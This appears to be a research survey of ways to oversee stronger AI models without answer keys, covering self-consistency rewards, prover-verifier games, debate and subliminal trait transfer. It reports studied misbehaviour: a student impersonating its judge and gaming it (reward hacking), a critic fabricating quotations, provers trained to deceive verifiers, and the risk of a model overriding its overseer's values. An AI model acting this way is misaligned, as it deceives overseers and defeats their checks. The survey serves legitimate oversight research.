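The overseer could train the student to imitate a weak teacher's unfiltered traces, or reward the student for something that correlates with correctness. Researchers can only measure how well these substitutes for checking work by using problems with known answers, so the accuracy figures below all come from tasks that are easier to check than the overseer's.

### Agreement among the model's own answers

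When nobody can check the answer, training can instead reward the attempts that match the model's most common answer. *CoRE* (2026) describes this method, known as test-time reinforcement learning.

More attempts protect against an unlucky sample, but they make the majority answer more likely to be wrong if the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the question is whether the tax would reduce employment, and the model answers correctly 45% of the time. The majority answer is right about 38% of the time with 9 attempts, about 16% with 101, and less than 0.1% with 1,001.

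*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The model's attempts agree more as training goes on, so the overseer can't treat growing agreement as a sign of progress.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about rewards that a model generates for itself. These rewards amplify the model's existing preferences, which helps as long as its confidence correlates with correctness. Every method in the study eventually collapsed when pushed beyond what the model knew, however carefully the researchers tuned it.

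*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reaches a less absolute conclusion. In its experiments, models that were confident at the start never collapsed, even with much longer training. Collapse was worse when there were more training problems and when the starting model was less certain. The paper attributes collapse to a direction of change shared by the problems, and removing that direction prevented collapse entirely. This is compatible with Wilson's finding that unrelated errors largely cancel out, if collapse happens when the errors are in the same direction.

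This is bad for the overseer, because a model is likely to be uncertain about very hard problems, and a confident model may avoid collapse even when it is wrong.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Two long proofs of the same theorem will almost never match. Ten policy analyses might all conclude that employment will fall, but for incompatible reasons, and voting would reward them equally. STONE uses agreement only to choose easier problems, but it too requires short answers.

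### The probability of a reference answer

Sometimes a reference answer exists but no program can tell whether the student's answer means the same thing. Suppose the overseer finds an archive of older tax analyses by respected economists. One concludes that "employment falls slightly, mostly among part-time workers", while the student writes "a small drop, concentrated in part-time jobs". A program that compares the wording would mark the student's answer wrong.

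Several methods avoid the comparison. The student writes its reasoning $z$ about a problem $x$, and the researchers look up the probability that it would then give the reference answer $y^\star$:

$$r(z)=p_S(y^\star\mid x,z)$$

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) shows that this is the same objective as rewarding checked answers when only one form of the answer is correct. If the student samples an answer after its reasoning $z$, the answer passes the check with exactly this probability. The reward is therefore the average check result over all the answers the student could give after $z$, without the noise of sampling just one.

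The two objectives differ when there are many correct wordings. A student that spreads 90% of its probability evenly over ten good wordings, one of which is the reference, gets a reward of only 0.09. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) proposes a softer measure, in which the student writes its own answer and the reward is the expected probability of the reference given that answer. An answer with the same meaning should make the reference more likely even if the words differ. The paper reports good results in mathematics and other domains. Long references are also a problem because the probability of a whole passage is tiny even when each word is fairly predictable. *RLPR* (2025) uses the probabilities of individual tokens and sets no limit on length.

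Unlike Cetin and colleagues' teacher, the writer here hasn't seen the solution and so can't copy it. But if the economist was wrong, training still favors reasoning that leads to the same mistake.

The method hardly applies to proofs. A proof's conclusion is the theorem, which the question already states, so the student could assign the conclusion a high probability after almost any text. The overseer would need a complete reference proof, and a valid proof that used a different approach could score badly against it.

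### Whether a weaker reader can follow the text

An overseer who can't write a proof might still be able to follow a clear one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can judge. They wanted the reader to accept the model's correct solutions and reject wrong ones, even when an equally capable model wrote the wrong ones to deceive the reader.

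The reader, or verifier, was a small model from the GPT-4 family, and the writer, or prover, was a much larger one. Both worked on school problems from GSM8K and similar generated ones. In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles, as a helpful writer of correct solutions and as a sneaky writer of wrong ones that look right. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the batch. The prover's reward was

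$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The next round's verifier trained partly on the new solutions, so it saw the tricks that had worked before.

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer and became largely unintelligible. Contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them less accurately and more slowly than the solutions it wrote before training. After the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before training, and the prover had become much more accurate. But it was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap known as the legibility tax.

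Training worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

The game needs an answer key because the reward depends on whether each solution is correct. Without a key, the helpful and sneaky roles would both be rewarded for convincing the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues used that reward to attack their verifiers, and counted an attack as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until round 4, while verifiers ten times that size resisted every attack after the initial round, for as long as the attacks ran. An overseer could therefore train a verifier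 on problems with known answers and then use it on problems without them, though nobody knows whether a verifier trained this way on school arithmetic would remain reliable on 200-page proofs.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who must decide whether to accept one model's answer. In its protocol, the person bases that decision only on checks with a known maximum chance of passing a false claim. If a false claim passes each check at most one time in five, it passes all of five checks at most about three times in 10,000. The limit for each check must hold whatever the model said earlier, because the model's answers can influence which questions the person asks next. For a tax analysis, the person could look up cited figures or recalculate totals. But some claims, such as what employers would have done without the tax, may have no check with a known error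 rate.

### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognize it when an opponent points it out. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) used this idea to improve the labels in Burns and colleagues' experiment. Two copies of a model with 14 billion parameters argued for opposite answers to each question over three turns. Four models with 7 billion parameters trained on the debates and correct labels, then labeled new questions. The larger model trained on the average of their labels.

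| Task | Weak model | Student, ordinary weak labels | Student, labels from debate | Student, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a text) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (everyday situations) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (preferred chatbot responses) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

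On SciQ, debate raised the share of the gap recovered from 44% to 77%, a gain of only 1.1 points of accuracy. On AnthropicHH the share doubled from 35% to 70%, but every accuracy score on that dataset, including the one with correct labels, is near chance. Consultancy, in which a single model argues for a randomly chosen answer, didn't help on SciQ at all. The experiment shows how to get more out of a limited supply of correct labels, but the method still needs them because the weak models use them to learn to read debates.

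*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well a weaker judge could label a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems without extra training. A critic read each answer and said whether it agreed. Compared with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed, this raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. In the pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. One critique helped as much as a longer exchange.

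The judges may have been checking less than this suggests. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report recall, meaning how often a judge recognized the truth. For a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge that had benefited from debate, recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. The critic is more often wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers think the judges were probably just accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, which would leave the decision to the critic if an overseer did the same.

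### Training against a judge without an answer key

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to the overseer's situation by keeping true answers out of training. The student was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which was not updated during training. The judge voted eight times on whether each solution to a competition-style mathematics problem had the right final answer, and the student's reward was the share of favorable votes.

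With the judge alone, accuracy rose to 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The student had learned to exploit the judge's errors, a behavior called reward hacking. It declared problems flawed, used authoritative language and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions included such comments.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read each solution and argued against it. The critic's reward was the share of votes the solution didn't get. Accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed there. Training with true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain for an overseer without an answer key, who couldn't tell when accuracy had begun to fall.

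The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials, the judge favored long texts, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to at most 150 words, but this also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solution was based on a misreading of the question. Letting the student reply recovered much of the lost accuracy. In another test, they used correct labels to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned this only slowly, even though it could learn to recognize correct solutions itself.

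Kenton and colleagues warn that it may be harder to tell merely persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective fields than in mathematics. A tax analysis would be one example.

### Explanations that mislead

A teacher can also mislead on purpose. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had one model explain questions to a weaker one, which read the explanations in its prompt before answering and was not trained on them. Usually the teacher estimated which questions its explanations would help with most, and explained those first. To make it misleading, Saha and colleagues reversed the order, so the teacher began with questions where an explanation was likely to help least or do harm. After the teacher had explained 60% of the questions, the student did no better than chance.

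That result is less severe than it sounds, because the questions had yes-or-no answers and one of the students in the study scored only 58% when it relied on its own explanations, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. It matters for oversight because the harm came from the teacher's choice of which questions to explain, which an overseer reading the explanations one at a time wouldn't notice. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues gave the teacher examples of false explanations to imitate, which lowered the student's accuracy by only 2 points compared with ordinary explanations.

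Training can encourage misleading answers even when nobody intends it to. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2025) showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots on people's judgments, can encourage answers that are convincing but factually flawed. Kirchner and colleagues trained a "sneaky prover" to deceive a small model, and its solutions also became harder for human contractors to see through. Over successive rounds, its mistakes became fewer and more subtle, such as one wrong translation of a sentence into an equation. The test with contractors was a pilot study, and the researchers say its design had flaws.

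A program could detect the invalid traces behind some of the right answers in Puduppully and colleagues' study, but it couldn't check explanations like these. The overseer would miss a persuasive mistake in a policy analysis, and training would then reinforce it.

### Traits that pass through harmless text

A student model can learn things from a text that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical experiment. The researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. Although the lists never mention cats, a student trained on them sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal and begins answers with "Purrfect!"

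Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues saw it only when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. If that is right, training all the parameters might avoid the problem. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

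The condition on base models is a problem for self-distillation because the teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt, as the teacher obsessed with cats was. If the prompt contained a bias along with a useful reference solution, the student might learn the bias too. A weak teacher from another model family would be safer in this respect. None of the substitutes for checking would help, since a critic would find nothing wrong with a list of numbers.

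### Eliciting what the student knows or teaching it mistakes

Some researchers think imperfect supervision may be enough. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* states the hope that a strong pretrained model already represents the relevant tasks well, so a weak supervisor only has to bring out what the model knows. On this view, the supervisor's mistakes matter little because they are harder to learn than the truth.

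The opposing view is that this holds only for scattered mistakes, and that a student will learn a mistake its teacher makes every time. Errors that remain after a vote, a reader's check and a debate are likely to be ones the teacher makes every time, because those checks remove the errors that are easy to notice.

Kenton and colleagues' run with the judge alone supports one view early in training and the other later. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems, but training on its votes raised the student to 72.6%, so a weak judge can bring out ability that it lacks. A student told to give wrong answers stopped following that instruction during training and reached about the same peak, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. Then, with the same judge and the same kind of reward, the student learned to exploit the judge's errors and got worse.

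An experiment could separate the two views by planting a systematic, persuasive error in the teacher's explanations. A weak teacher would write analyses of simulated economies, where the researchers can check what really happens. Whenever two quantities move together, the teacher would claim that one causes the other and give a plausible reason. The student would train on these analyses without seeing the true outcomes. The results would favor elicitation if the student rejected the false claims and kept the sound ones, and if more capable students did so more often. They would favor the opposing view if students made the mistake more often than before training, especially in economies unlike those in the training data, while a judge's approval went up. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teacher's errors, which points towards elicitation, but nobody had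 chosen those errors to be persuasive.

The experiment should also test the strong model without training, instructed only to write the most accurate analysis it can. If it does as well as the trained student, the explanations elicited nothing beyond what the instruction alone did.

Real policy analyses add a difficulty that a simulation would leave out, because they depend on values as well as facts. If a student disagrees with the overseer about a proof and is right, the overseer should welcome the correction. But a tax analysis also depends on how much weight to give jobs relative to prices or public services, and the overseer may want the student to follow the explanations closely on that question. A student that has learned to treat its teacher's judgments as noisy versions of something better could correct the overseer's economics but also override the overseer's values.
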